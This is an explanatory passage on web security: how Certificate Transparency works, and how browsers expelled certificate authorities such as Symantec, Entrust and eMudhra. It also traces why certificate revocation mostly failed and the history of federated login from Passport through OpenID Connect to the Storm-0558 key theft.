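A site owner can see every logged certificate for her address, including who issued it and when it expires. If she didn't request one of them, she can complain to the CA and to the browser makers.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without being caught. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator computes the digest of each, hashes the digests of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single value, which he signs and publishes. Any change to a certificate would change that value. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the digest of D and the joint digest of A and B, and anyone can recompute the final value from those and C. Each extra digest in a proof doubles the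 number of certificates the log can hold, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about thirty. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, and its public record helps only if somebody reads it. On 3 September 2025, Zhang told a public Mozilla mailing list that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 (*Incident Report*, 2025). Many people's devices use the Cloudflare service at that address to look up websites, so a false certificate for it could help an attacker see or redirect those lookups. Cloudflare counted twelve such certificates, the first from February 2024 (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025).

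Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse, but it hadn't noticed the certificates for a year and a half, even though it runs a log and offers customers a monitoring service. It wrote that its own alerts had not covered certificates for numerical addresses. CyberInsider reported that the issuer operated under Microsoft's root programme. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust the issuer, so the risk was to users of Windows programs that rely on Microsoft's list.

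### Expelling a large issuer

Removing DigiNotar caused serious disruption in the Netherlands but had little effect elsewhere. Symantec was harder to remove because, by Google's count, it had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid on the web in 2015. Dropping it overnight would have broken a large part of the web.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec staff had issued a test certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec dismissed the employees involved and later acknowledged many more test certificates. In March 2017, Google's engineers said that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision, and that at least 30,000 were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that 127 certificates were faulty and had harmed nobody.

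Google went ahead in stages. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Meanwhile, Symantec had sold the business to its competitor DigiCert for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. No single false Symantec certificate had done as much damage as DigiNotar's, but Symantec, the largest commercial issuer, still lost its place because browser makers no longer believed that it supervised its own work.

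Entrust, another long-established CA, lost the trust of Chrome and Mozilla in 2024 over a series of compliance failures, including its reluctance to revoke thousands of certificates that broke the industry's rules. Cloudflare reports that both browsers decided to stop trusting new Entrust certificates after November 2024, and that Entrust turned to another CA, SSL.com, to keep supplying its customers. Certificates issued before the cut-off remained valid until they expired, so no site went offline that day.

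The logs let browser makers use this gentler method. Without them, a dishonest CA could avoid a cut-off by backdating new certificates. The Chinese CA WoSign did that to get around a ban on an outdated kind of signature, and browser makers expelled it in 2016. Now a browser can use the log's timestamp, which the CA can't alter, instead of the certificate's own date.

In 2025 Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Chrome rejects by default any certificates they issued after 31 July of that year. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) explains the rule behind such decisions, which is that a CA's value to Chrome's users must outweigh the risk of continuing to trust it. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) described the news as wearily familiar and said that some CAs repeatedly fail to learn that principle.

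### Eight keys that anyone could guess

The most serious recent failure came to light in October 2026. eMudhra, an Indian company, had been on the browsers' lists of trusted issuers since 2018. On 17 October, a researcher who goes by Wayne sent the browser makers a short message he had signed with the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediate CAs. Anyone with those keys could have issued a certificate for any website.

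Wayne had not broken into anything. In the elliptic-curve keys that eMudhra used, software computes the public key from a private key, a number of up to 116 digits that is normally infeasible to guess. But India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found that all eight private keys were below 256, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026). An attacker could try all 255 possibilities almost instantly. eMudhra traced the keys to a session on 30 April 2025 in which its staff had encrypted and decrypted newly made keys, but it had not identified the precise cause. Anyone could therefore have exploited the flaw for more than 17 months.

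According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys on the day Wayne reported the problem, Apple did so two days later and Microsoft on 20 October. The logs contained no website certificate signed with any of the keys, and the main browsers would have rejected an unlogged one, so their users had been safe. At DigiNotar, by contrast, investigators never found out how many false certificates existed. Many other programs that connect to websites don't check for log timestamps, however, so an attacker who had found the keys first could have used them against those programs. Nobody knows whether that happened.

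Some of the harm again fell on honest users. Google planned to remove one of eMudhra's roots from Chrome on 27 October, which would invalidate legitimate certificates that depended on it. Mozilla also removed a root. Mozilla's public record of the incident, *eMudhra* (2026), links to reports that two Indian government sites would not load. India's technology ministry called the effects brief and very limited.

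eMudhra said that it had revoked the affected CAs within 14 hours of discovery. Even so, it announced on 22 October that it would leave the business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue and no longer justified the compliance burden and the scrutiny, as IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports. That percentage matters for security as well as for investors. A company may have little reason to spend much on a sideline, but browsers trusted eMudhra's sideline with every site on the web.

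### Certificates with a company's name on them

Since 2007, CAs have also sold extended validation (EV) certificates, for which they check a company's registration, address and telephone number. Browsers used to display the company's name in green beside the web address. A bank customer could in theory learn to look for the name and leave the site if it was missing.

In 2007, Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested an early version of the browser display that shows a site's verified company name in green. Their study of 27 people found that it did not help untrained users spot fake sites. Those who had read the instructions became more likely to accept real and fake sites alike. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues removed the green name for some Chrome users in an experiment. They found no sign that these users became more cautious, for example about entering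 a password.

In December 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that the company name in an EV certificate could mislead even people who noticed it. He registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware, and American states keep separate registers, so he could legally use the same name. A CA then sold him an EV certificate, and some browsers displayed "Stripe, Inc" next to the address of his site. Registering the company cost him $100 and the certificate cost $77, and the whole process took about 48 hours. The CA had made no mistake, since a company of that name existed and he owned it.

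Certificate authorities defended extended validation (EV) certificates by pointing out that very few phishing sites had them, but criminals had little need to buy one if visitors didn't notice when it was missing. Apple stopped showing the company name in 2018. In autumn 2019, Google and Mozilla moved it to a panel that users have to click to open.

### Who controls the list

Four American organisations decide which CAs the world's browsers accept, and Google has by far the most influence because Chrome is the most widely used browser. Besides expelling CAs, Google limits which keys and how many roots they can use. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027, because of emerging attacks. Sites that depend on such a key need a new certificate by then, or their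 visitors will see a full-page warning. DigiCert is moving its customers to new roots because Chrome will accept no more than two per CA from September 2027. Google also runs a CA, so it makes rules for its competitors.

European governments have objected to this power. The EU's 2024 revision of its digital identity law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that member states have approved, and to display the holder's legal identity. Several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against a draft of the revision, warning that a government could use such an issuer to intercept its citizens' traffic and that browser makers would not be free to remove it. The final text lets browser makers take precautions against a certificate that gives them good reason for concern, but they must notify the authorities, who can order them to end the precautions.

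Defenders of the browser makers argue that only browser makers have both the motive and the means to discipline certificate authorities (CAs). A CA's paying customers are website owners, who want a cheap certificate and a quick renewal. Visitors to those sites are harmed when a CA fails, but most have never heard of it. Browser makers lose users if browsing is unsafe, and they can withdraw trust from a CA with a software update.

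They also argue mostly in public. Mozilla keeps an open record of each CA's failures, and 124 people were following its record on eMudhra. Critics can sometimes change a decision. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* reports that comments from CAs shaped a limit on how long a root may stay on Chrome's list.

The history since 2011 mostly supports the defenders of central lists on security. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were dangerous only where a more permissive list accepted them, and a certificate authority that knew it was too big to remove would have had little reason to improve. The designers of Content Credentials, which record where a photograph came from, also chose a central list of accepted issuers. The defenders' case is weaker on accountability. Symantec could dispute Google's figures in public, but it had no independent body to appeal to.

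## Why revoking web certificates mostly failed

Thieves steal a single website's private key more often than browser makers have to expel a whole certificate authority (CA). The owner then needs a certificate for a new key, and the CA has to revoke the old certificate. Otherwise, the thief can use it until it expires to impersonate the site to anyone whose connection he controls. A CA can revoke a certificate in moments, but for most of the web's history the revocation didn't reach most browsers.

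### Lists and live checks

The older method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that a CA has withdrawn before they expired. A certificate usually contains the web address of the list on which it would appear if revoked. The browser downloads the list, checks the CA's signature and the date, and searches for the certificate's serial number. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an overview from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, includes an example of a Let's Encrypt list with 1,562 entries that was valid for nine days. A browser that kept a copy could therefore miss a new revocation for more than a week.

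Revocation lists can also be large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the list for the median certificate was 51 kB and the biggest list was 76 MB. Browser makers did not want visitors to wait for a download of that size.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the file with a query about one certificate. Suppose a customer opens her bank's page.

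1. The bank's server sends its certificate, which contains a serial number and the address of the CA's status server.
2. The browser sends the serial number to that address and waits.
3. The status server returns a short signed answer, which is "good", "revoked" or "unknown", with the time at which the answer runs out.
4. The browser checks the signature. It loads the page if the answer is "good" and blocks it if the answer is "revoked".
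5. The browser can reuse the answer until it runs out. In APNIC's example, that takes seven days.

A "good" response means only that the CA has not revoked a certificate with that number, not that it ever issued one. A false certificate missing from the CA's records, like some of DigiNotar's, could therefore pass the check.

### When no answer counts as "good"

Sometimes the status server is down or the request gets lost. If browsers refused to load the page in that case, which is called hard-fail, an outage at one CA would make thousands of working websites unreachable, and attackers would know which server to target. Most browser makers therefore chose soft-fail, in which the browser treats a missing answer as "good".

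Soft fail leaves customers unprotected during an attack. To use the bank's stolen key, a thief has to get between the customer and the bank, for example by running the Wi-Fi in a café. The OCSP request passes through his equipment unencrypted, and he can discard it. The browser gets no answer, accepts the revoked certificate and shows the customer the thief's copy of the login page. Adam Langley, one of the Google engineers who proposed Certificate Transparency, called online checks useless for this reason. Chrome stopped making them for ordinary certificates in 2012.

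Soft-fail checks still give some protection. A thief who diverts traffic near the bank's server can't block the request that a customer's browser sends to the CA. Liu and colleagues wanted browsers to hard-fail, rejecting any certificate whose revocation status they couldn't check. They argued that CAs with unreliable servers would then come under pressure from their own customers. They acknowledged that a user whose browser refuses a page that a rival browser opens will think her browser is broken.

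With a variant called OCSP stapling, the website fetches the CA's signed answer and sends it with the certificate. This saves the browser a request, but a thief who impersonates the site can leave the answer out. Owners could ask for a certificate marked "must staple", which tells browsers to require an answer, but very few did, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*.

### What browsers did in practice

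Liu and colleagues collected about five million valid website certificates from 74 internet scans made between October 2013 and March 2015, then checked daily whether the certificate authorities had revoked them. More than 8% of the unexpired certificates that websites had served had been revoked. Most of those revocations followed the Heartbleed bug, before which the figure was just over 1%. Websites had stopped using most of the revoked certificates, so less than 1% of the certificates still in use had been revoked. The main danger was therefore that a thief might present a certificate that its owner had retired.

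The researchers also built 244 tests and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser in its default settings both made every check and rejected every certificate whose status it could not get. Internet Explorer came closest, and version 11 rejected a website's certificate when it could not get the certificate's status. Unless a website had an extended validation certificate, Firefox checked only the website's own certificate and not the intermediate certificates above it. Chrome on a Mac made no revocation checks for ordinary certificates.

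No mobile browser checked whether certificates had been revoked. Android browsers asked websites to send the revocation status along with the certificate, but accepted the certificate even when the status was "revoked". Chrome had a list of revocations that Google selected and sent to browsers in advance, but it contained only 0.35% of all revocations. According to Liu and colleagues, website administrators saw little reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw little reason to check because administrators rarely revoked.

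### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that many web servers use for encryption. A visitor's computer can test a connection by sending the server a short message and stating its length, and the server sends the message back. The faulty versions didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory. An attacker who repeated this could sometimes collect the server's private key. OpenSSL kept no record of the messages.

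The Heartbleed bug became public on 7 April 2014, when up to 17% of encrypted web servers were vulnerable. Their owners had to update the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) measured how many did so among the million most popular websites. After three weeks, owners had fixed the software behind about 90% of the affected certificates, but they had replaced only 27% of the certificates at risk and revoked fewer than 13%.

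After the Heartbleed bug, revocations rose from an average of 29 a day to 1,414, though Cloudflare alone accounted for more than 19,000 on one day. Owners who replaced a certificate because of the bug left the old one unrevoked 60% of the time, and 4.1% of the replacements reused the old key, which made them pointless. Revocations fell every weekend, and 95% of certificate authorities had updated their revocation lists within the past day, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the delays came from people, either website owners or staff at the authorities. Some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020.

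Even owners who correctly revoked their certificates after a theft were only partly protected. As Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains, a thief could block the browser's online revocation check, and Chrome didn't make that check for most certificates.

### What OCSP told the issuer

An OCSP request gives the CA the visitor's internet address and identifies the website she is about to open. Anyone along the route can read it too. Investigators used such requests to count DigiNotar's victims, but a government could use the same kind of record to find out who was reading a banned newspaper.

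Let's Encrypt closed its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). The service had been handling about 340 billion requests a month. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep the information from these requests, but Aas noted that it could do so by accident or be legally compelled to. Google's own CA also planned to end its service, but postponed the date to 1 May 2026 because customers had asked for more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

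On the web, OCSP exposes the relying party, because its requests reveal to the certificate authority which sites a browser visits. If people held the credentials, an issuer that answered such requests would learn every service where each person signed in, which unlinkability is meant to prevent.

### Sending every browser the whole list

Firefox now avoids the request by keeping a complete list of revoked certificates on the user's computer. The revocation lists of all the CAs that Mozilla accepts total about 300 MB, too much to download every day. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how its engineers cut the daily download to an average of 300 kB.

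CRLite uses filters, compact tables that test whether an item belongs to a set. The first filter flags every revoked certificate but also some valid ones. Mozilla can find these false alarms in advance, because the Certificate Transparency logs show which certificates exist, and a second filter corrects them. Firefox updates its copy of the filters every 12 hours. Because it checks certificates against this copy, the check doesn't reveal which sites the user visits, and an attacker on the network has no revocation request to block. The attacker could block the updates, but Firefox would still have the last copy it downloaded.

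Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and dropped OCSP for ordinary certificates in version 142. As CRLite replaced OCSP, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds. Mozilla has since extended CRLite to Android, where browsers did not check whether certificates had been revoked in 2015.

CRLite, the system Firefox uses, shows that revocation can work, but most people use other browsers. Mozilla found that Chrome's list used twice as much bandwidth as CRLite and included only about 35,000 of the four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Google's approach makes sense if it can pick out the dangerous cases, since many revocations are only administrative. Mozilla replies that about half of all revocations have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably tell which ones matter.

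Revocation lists also depend on the CA publishing them correctly. In June 2026, a database fault temporarily left recent revocations out of some lists, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026).

### Letting certificates expire sooner

Every browser already checks expiry dates. This needs no request that a thief could block, and it works even if the owner never notices the theft. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives the inadequacy of revocation lists and OCSP as one of the reasons. All four browser makers and 25 CAs voted in favour, five CAs abstained and nobody voted against. Helme, a security researcher who had hoped for this result, sets out the dates:

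| Date of issue | Longest lifetime allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Wilson (2024) explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* that the 47-day limit leaves a margin for CAs that issue 45-day certificates. Owners can then renew every 30 days, after two-thirds of the certificate's lifetime.

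Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Since January 2026 any customer has been able to choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days, and contains no address for revocation checks. In May it also began offering 45-day certificates. The default is still 90 days, but it is scheduled to drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and to 45 days on 16 February 2028, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*.

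We can estimate the benefit by assuming that revocation has no effect and that a thief is equally likely to copy a key at any time during its certificate's lifetime of L days. The thief could then use the key for the rest of that lifetime, which is L/2 days on average. The last column of the table assumes that owners renew after two-thirds of the lifetime.

| Lifetime | Average time a stolen key stays useful | Chance it is still useful after 30 days | Renewals a year |
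| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 398 days | 199 days | 92% | 1.4 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 67% | 6 |
| 47 days | 23.5 days | 36% | 12 |
| 6 days | 3 days | 0% | 91 |

A six-day certificate therefore stops a thief about as quickly as a working OCSP check would have, since browsers could reuse an OCSP answer for a week. The averages are somewhat too low for owners who renew early. If a server uses each key only for the first two-thirds of the certificate's lifetime and then deletes it, any theft has to happen in that period, so a stolen key stays useful for two-thirds of the lifetime on average, or 60 days for a 90-day certificate.

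The estimate also assumes that each renewal uses a new key. Zhang and colleagues found that up to 53% of replacement certificates in their data reused the old key. Certificates are public, so a thief who has the old key can use it with every new certificate until the owner changes the key. Shorter lifetimes also don't help if an intruder still has access to the server and can copy the new key.

### The cost of frequent renewal

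An owner can renew a certificate by hand once a year, but not 91 times a year. Let's Encrypt advises against manual renewal even for 45-day certificates. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reports that TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained in the vote, warned that owners who couldn't automate renewal might go back to unencrypted pages. Going back is less attractive now that Chrome asks users for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site, but an owner whose renewals keep failing may have no better option.

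Frequent renewal also makes site owners more dependent on the CA being available. On 8 May 2026 Let's Encrypt found that some of its own intermediate certificates lacked a required field, and it stopped issuing all certificates. The halt lasted from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident*. Existing certificates kept working, so few visitors would have noticed. An owner who renews a 90-day certificate after two-thirds of its lifetime has 30 days to retry if renewal fails. With a six-day (160-hour) certificate, the owner has only about 53 hours, so an outage over a long weekend could take the site offline. According to de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*, Let's Encrypt serves about 700 million websites. It has no plans to make six-day certificates the default.

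Automatic renewal also helps when a CA has to revoke many certificates at once. In July 2026 HARICA, a Greek CA that supplies European universities, found that it had broken its own certificate policy. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), a notice from the Czech research network, told administrators that HARICA would revoke every server certificate it had issued to them between 27 March and 20 July under the universities' shared scheme. Some administrators had just replaced their certificates because of an earlier HARICA incident and had to do it again. HM, a university in Munich, switched its certificate portal to Let's Encrypt within days. Its *Revocation of certificates by HARICA* (2026) warned that some browsers might take a while to treat the old certificates as invalid.

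Mozilla requires certificate authorities to rehearse a mass revocation every year. In its 2026 exercise, Let's Encrypt (2026) pretended to have missed a rule change and planned to signal its customers' software to renew the affected test certificates immediately. During Heartbleed, website owners had to hear about the bug and replace their certificates themselves.

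## Federated login: signing in with an account held elsewhere

A web certificate identifies a site but not its visitors, so most sites have asked each customer to make up a username and password. Many customers use the same password everywhere. Federated login lets a customer sign in with an account she already has at another company, called the identity provider. In effect, the provider issues her a new credential at every login. The credential usually expires within hours, so a stolen one is useful for much less time than a stolen website key.

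### What happens after a click on the button

Many login buttons use OpenID Connect, a standard that the OpenID Foundation, an industry body, published in 2014. Suppose Maria wants to order prints from an online photo shop and clicks "Sign in with Google". Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) describe the usual sequence of steps in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*.

1. The shop redirects Maria's browser to Google. The request identifies the shop, the page to which Google should return her, and the information the shop wants, such as her name and email address.
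2. Google asks for her password or some other proof. If her browser already holds a cookie (a small file) from an earlier Google login, Google may skip this step.
3. Google asks whether she agrees to share the information. It normally asks only the first time.
4. Google redirects her browser back to the shop with a one-time code.
5. The shop's server sends the code straight to Google's server, along with a secret that only the shop and Google know.
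6. Google's server replies with an ID token, which is the signed credential, and an access token, with which the shop can request more information.
7. The shop checks the ID token, signs Maria in and puts its own cookie in her browser.

The code travels through Maria's browser, where malicious software might copy it, but a thief without the shop's secret can't exchange it for a token. The signature on the ID token shows that it came from Google. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* defines the other fields, and each of them blocks a different attack or mistake.

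| Field | In Maria's token | What could go wrong if the shop ignored it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | Google | Some other identity provider could vouch for Google's users |
| Subject | A long number that stands for her account | A shop that went by email address could hand her account to the address's next owner |
| Audience | The photo shop | A dishonest site could reuse a token she gave it and enter the shop as Maria |
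| Expiry | An hour from now | An old token would work forever |
| Nonce | A random string from the shop's request | A thief could replay a token that the shop had already accepted |

Sites that offer federated login often leave out some of its protections. *SSO-Monitor* (Westers, Wich and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,020 Apple, Facebook and Google logins with a program that signed in to websites automatically. It found that 447 had no defence against forged login requests and another 337 had a weak one. Without that defence, an attacker can start a login and trick a user's browser into finishing it, so that the user unknowingly uploads photos to the attacker's account. The researchers also estimated that in 200 cases, sites and identity providers exchanged a user's data without the user noticing.

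Even a perfect login proves only that whoever is at the browser controls a particular Google account. This is like proving that a key is the same one as before, which is the weakest thing a credential can prove. Google lets one person open several accounts, and it may know little more about their owner than a phone number. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) points out that a site also can't tell whether Google accepted a password or a passkey, which is a phishing-resistant private key stored on the user's device.

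### Lending part of an account

OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard for giving a program limited access to an account. Before OAuth, a photo shop that wanted to fetch Maria's pictures from her online album might ask for her album password. The shop could then read or delete everything in the album until she changed the password.

With OAuth, Maria approves a specific request, such as permission to read her pictures. The album service gives the shop an access token that allows only this, typically for about an hour. If the shop needs longer access, the service also issues a refresh token, which the shop can exchange for new access tokens until Maria withdraws her permission. People now grant AI agents access to their email and calendars in the same way.

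Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, like a cinema ticket. A thief who copies one doesn't need the user's password, so a stronger password wouldn't stop him.

### Passport

Microsoft launched Passport in 1999 as a single login for its own sites and for outside sites that joined. In *Risks of the Passport single signon protocol*, Kormann and Rubin reported in 2000 that Passport had 40 million users and handled more than 400 logins a second. They also found that it could tell Netscape users they had logged out when they had not, which was dangerous on a shared computer.

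Because every login went through Microsoft, the company could see who visited which site and when. A coalition of privacy and consumer groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 2002 the FTC charged that Microsoft had overstated Passport's security and misrepresented its privacy practices, since it had kept a personally identifiable sign-in history for each user for a limited time. The agency found no breach, but Microsoft accepted 20 years of independent audits, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC*. Passport remained the login for Microsoft's own services, but outside sites lost interest, and eBay dropped it in January 2005.

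That year Kim Cameron, Microsoft's architect of identity, published "The Laws of Identity", a paper that DiResta calls canonical. He observed that the internet had no identity layer, or built-in way to know who is at the other end of a connection, and proposed seven rules for building one. A system should release as little information as possible, and only with the user's consent. It should involve only parties with a justifiable place in the relationship between user and site. It should give private individuals a different identifier at each site, so that sites can't match their records. It should support many identity providers, be understandable to ordinary people, and look and behave consistently wherever they use it.

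Cameron, who worked at Microsoft, used the company's login service as an example of breaking the third rule. People accepted that Microsoft should run the login for its own sites. But most other companies saw no reason for it to stand between them and their customers, and few customers wanted one company to know about everything they did online.

### OpenID

The programmer Brad Fitzpatrick designed OpenID in 2005 for the blogging site LiveJournal. Anyone could run an identity provider, and any site could accept logins from any provider without asking permission. A user's identity was a web address, such as her blog's. She typed it into a site's login box, and the site redirected her to the provider for that address, which confirmed that the address was hers.

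Large companies such as Google and Yahoo became OpenID providers. *A billion keys, but few locks* (Sun, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2010) found that by 2010 there were more than a billion OpenID-enabled accounts, but only a few sites accepted them. The paper attributed this to the business model. A site that accepted OpenID took on extra work and relied on servers run by others, but it got little in return and faced little pressure from users or providers to join.

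The software company 37signals accepted OpenID for about three years and announced in 2011 that it would stop. InfoQ (2011) reports that only 1% of its customers used OpenID, mostly because it had once been the only way to use a single login for all of the company's products. When an OpenID provider broke down, customers who relied on it couldn't log in and contacted 37signals for help.

Users had their own reasons to avoid federated login. *What Makes Users Refuse Web Single Sign-On?* (2011) found that 71% of participants wrongly believed that the site they were signing in to received their OpenID password, and half could not recognise a fake Google login form even when prompted to look. Other worries were better founded. Some 26% mentioned the danger of a single point of failure, 40% hesitated to release their profile information, and 36% had concerns about using such a login on sites that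 held valuable personal information or seemed untrustworthy. More than 60% said they would use it on sites they trusted if it had a better interface and gave them more control over privacy, though what people say in a study is weak evidence of what they will do later. The finding about fake forms is harder to dismiss, because OpenID trained people to type their passwords into pages that an unfamiliar site had sent them to.

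In *Can We Fix the Security Economics of Federated Authentication?*, Anderson concluded that users and sites were rational to be wary of OpenID, because its providers accepted no liability and governments could secretly force them to log in as a customer. He thought 3D Secure, the password step that card companies had added to online payments, had poor security, usability and privacy. Yet it had become the most widely deployed single login in the world, because shops that used it paid lower fees and were less often liable for disputed payments.

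### What the large platforms offered

Facebook Connect, which opened to all sites at the end of 2008, gave sites customer data they wanted, including a customer's real name and picture and which of her friends were also members. With her permission, a site could also post her activity on Facebook, where those friends would see it. Users clicked a button with a familiar logo and didn't have to remember a web address. By October 2012, Facebook accounted for 54% of logins made through social networks, by one industry count.

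At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about a user's friends as well as the user. A personality quiz installed by about 300,000 people used this access to collect data on as many as 87 million, which its developer passed to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook began to restrict access to friends' data in 2014.

Google's button gave sites less data, but it supplied an email address that Google had confirmed. In 2019 Apple used its control of the iPhone to spread its own login, which lets users hide their email address. It announced that apps with a Google or Facebook login would have to offer Apple's too. Apple has since loosened the rule somewhat.

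Ghasemisharif and colleagues found in 2018 that 6.3% of the million most popular websites accepted a login from at least one of 65 providers. *OrionLink* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 45,000 such sites, or 4.5%, for the major providers alone. The two counts covered different providers, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. Outside logins are more common on the most popular sites, and Westers and colleagues found an Apple, Facebook or Google login on 1,632 of the top 10,000. Google is the dominant provider. Bhardwaj and Sastry found its login on roughly 70–75% of sites that support passkeys and also offer an outside login.

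Cameron's third rule was a poor predictor of which systems sites would adopt, since it is difficult to see why Google has a more justifiable place between Maria and a photo shop than Microsoft had in 1999. Sites will accept a third party if it brings them more customers. The rule is a better predictor for accounts where a mistake is expensive. Banks, for example, don't generally let customers sign in with a Facebook account.

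### GOV.UK Verify

A Google or Facebook login isn't enough for paying out benefits, because the government needs to know who the claimant is. The UK's solution was GOV.UK Verify, which began public trials in 2014. A citizen chose a company such as Experian, Barclays or the Post Office, which checked her passport or driving licence against official records and looked at other evidence, such as her credit history. She could then use that company's login for any government service that had joined.

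The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared the results with the plans:

| | Target | Result by February 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% |
| Estimated benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million |

The 48% success rate is an overestimate because it leaves out people who gave up before choosing a company. It also doesn't count problems after verification. In 2018, 8.3% of the people who verified their identity to use the driver licensing agency's services still couldn't use them, because their details didn't match the agency's records. Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, was Verify's biggest customer and had planned to use it for 90% of claimants. About 70% of claimants tried to sign up, and only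 38% managed it. The welfare department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on checking people's identities by hand.

Departments had little reason to support Verify. The Cabinet Office, the ministry in charge, did not make it compulsory early on, and 11 of the 19 services also offered another way to sign in. The tax authority kept its own system, partly because Verify couldn't handle businesses or accountants who acted for clients. The Cabinet Office also invoiced six other departments and agencies for a total of £2 million, sending one agency's invoices to the wrong address, and none of the six paid.

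Verify and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million by September 2018, or about £43 for each person who had signed up by the following February. The companies received an average of about £22 for each new identity they verified to the main standard. Officials had expected that price to fall as more people signed up, but too few did.

Verify had low take-up partly because it checked people's identities properly. Facebook could enrol nearly everyone because it turned almost nobody away, while about half of those who tried to sign up for Verify were rejected or dropped out. The National Audit Office credited Verify with helping to define identity standards, but found it hard to justify the repeated decisions to continue the programme. The government closed Verify in 2023 and replaced it with GOV.UK One Login, which it runs itself.

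### A seven-year-old key

A shop that accepts Google logins uses Google's public key to check every login token. Anyone who gets the matching private key can forge a token in any customer's name, for any site that accepts Google logins, without knowing a password. In this respect, an identity provider's signing key resembles a certificate authority's.

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading other people's email with forged Microsoft tokens. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents, lists 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts among the victims. The group opened the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the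 State Department alone.

The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing consumer keys that year after the manual process led to a large outage. It had no alarm to warn staff about old keys.

The second mistake was that Microsoft's email service didn't check whether the key used to sign a token had authority over the mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft had published a combined list of valid keys for consumer and business accounts, but it hadn't properly updated the software that its own programs and its partners' programs used to tell the two kinds apart. The email service therefore accepted a token signed with the consumer key as genuine for government mailboxes.

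The State Department's security staff noticed unusual activity in its mail systems on 15 June, a month after the intrusion began. The next day, an alert the department had written to monitor mailbox access went off several times, and the staff contacted Microsoft. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. As with DigiNotar, the issuer learned of the forgeries from an outsider. Web certificates now appear in public logs, but nobody publishes login tokens, so a victim has no equivalent record to search.

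Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. It investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained it, and in September it published the one it considered most probable, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file and told the Board so in November, but did not correct the public account until March 2024. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, and found that other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked.

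### Attacks that need no key

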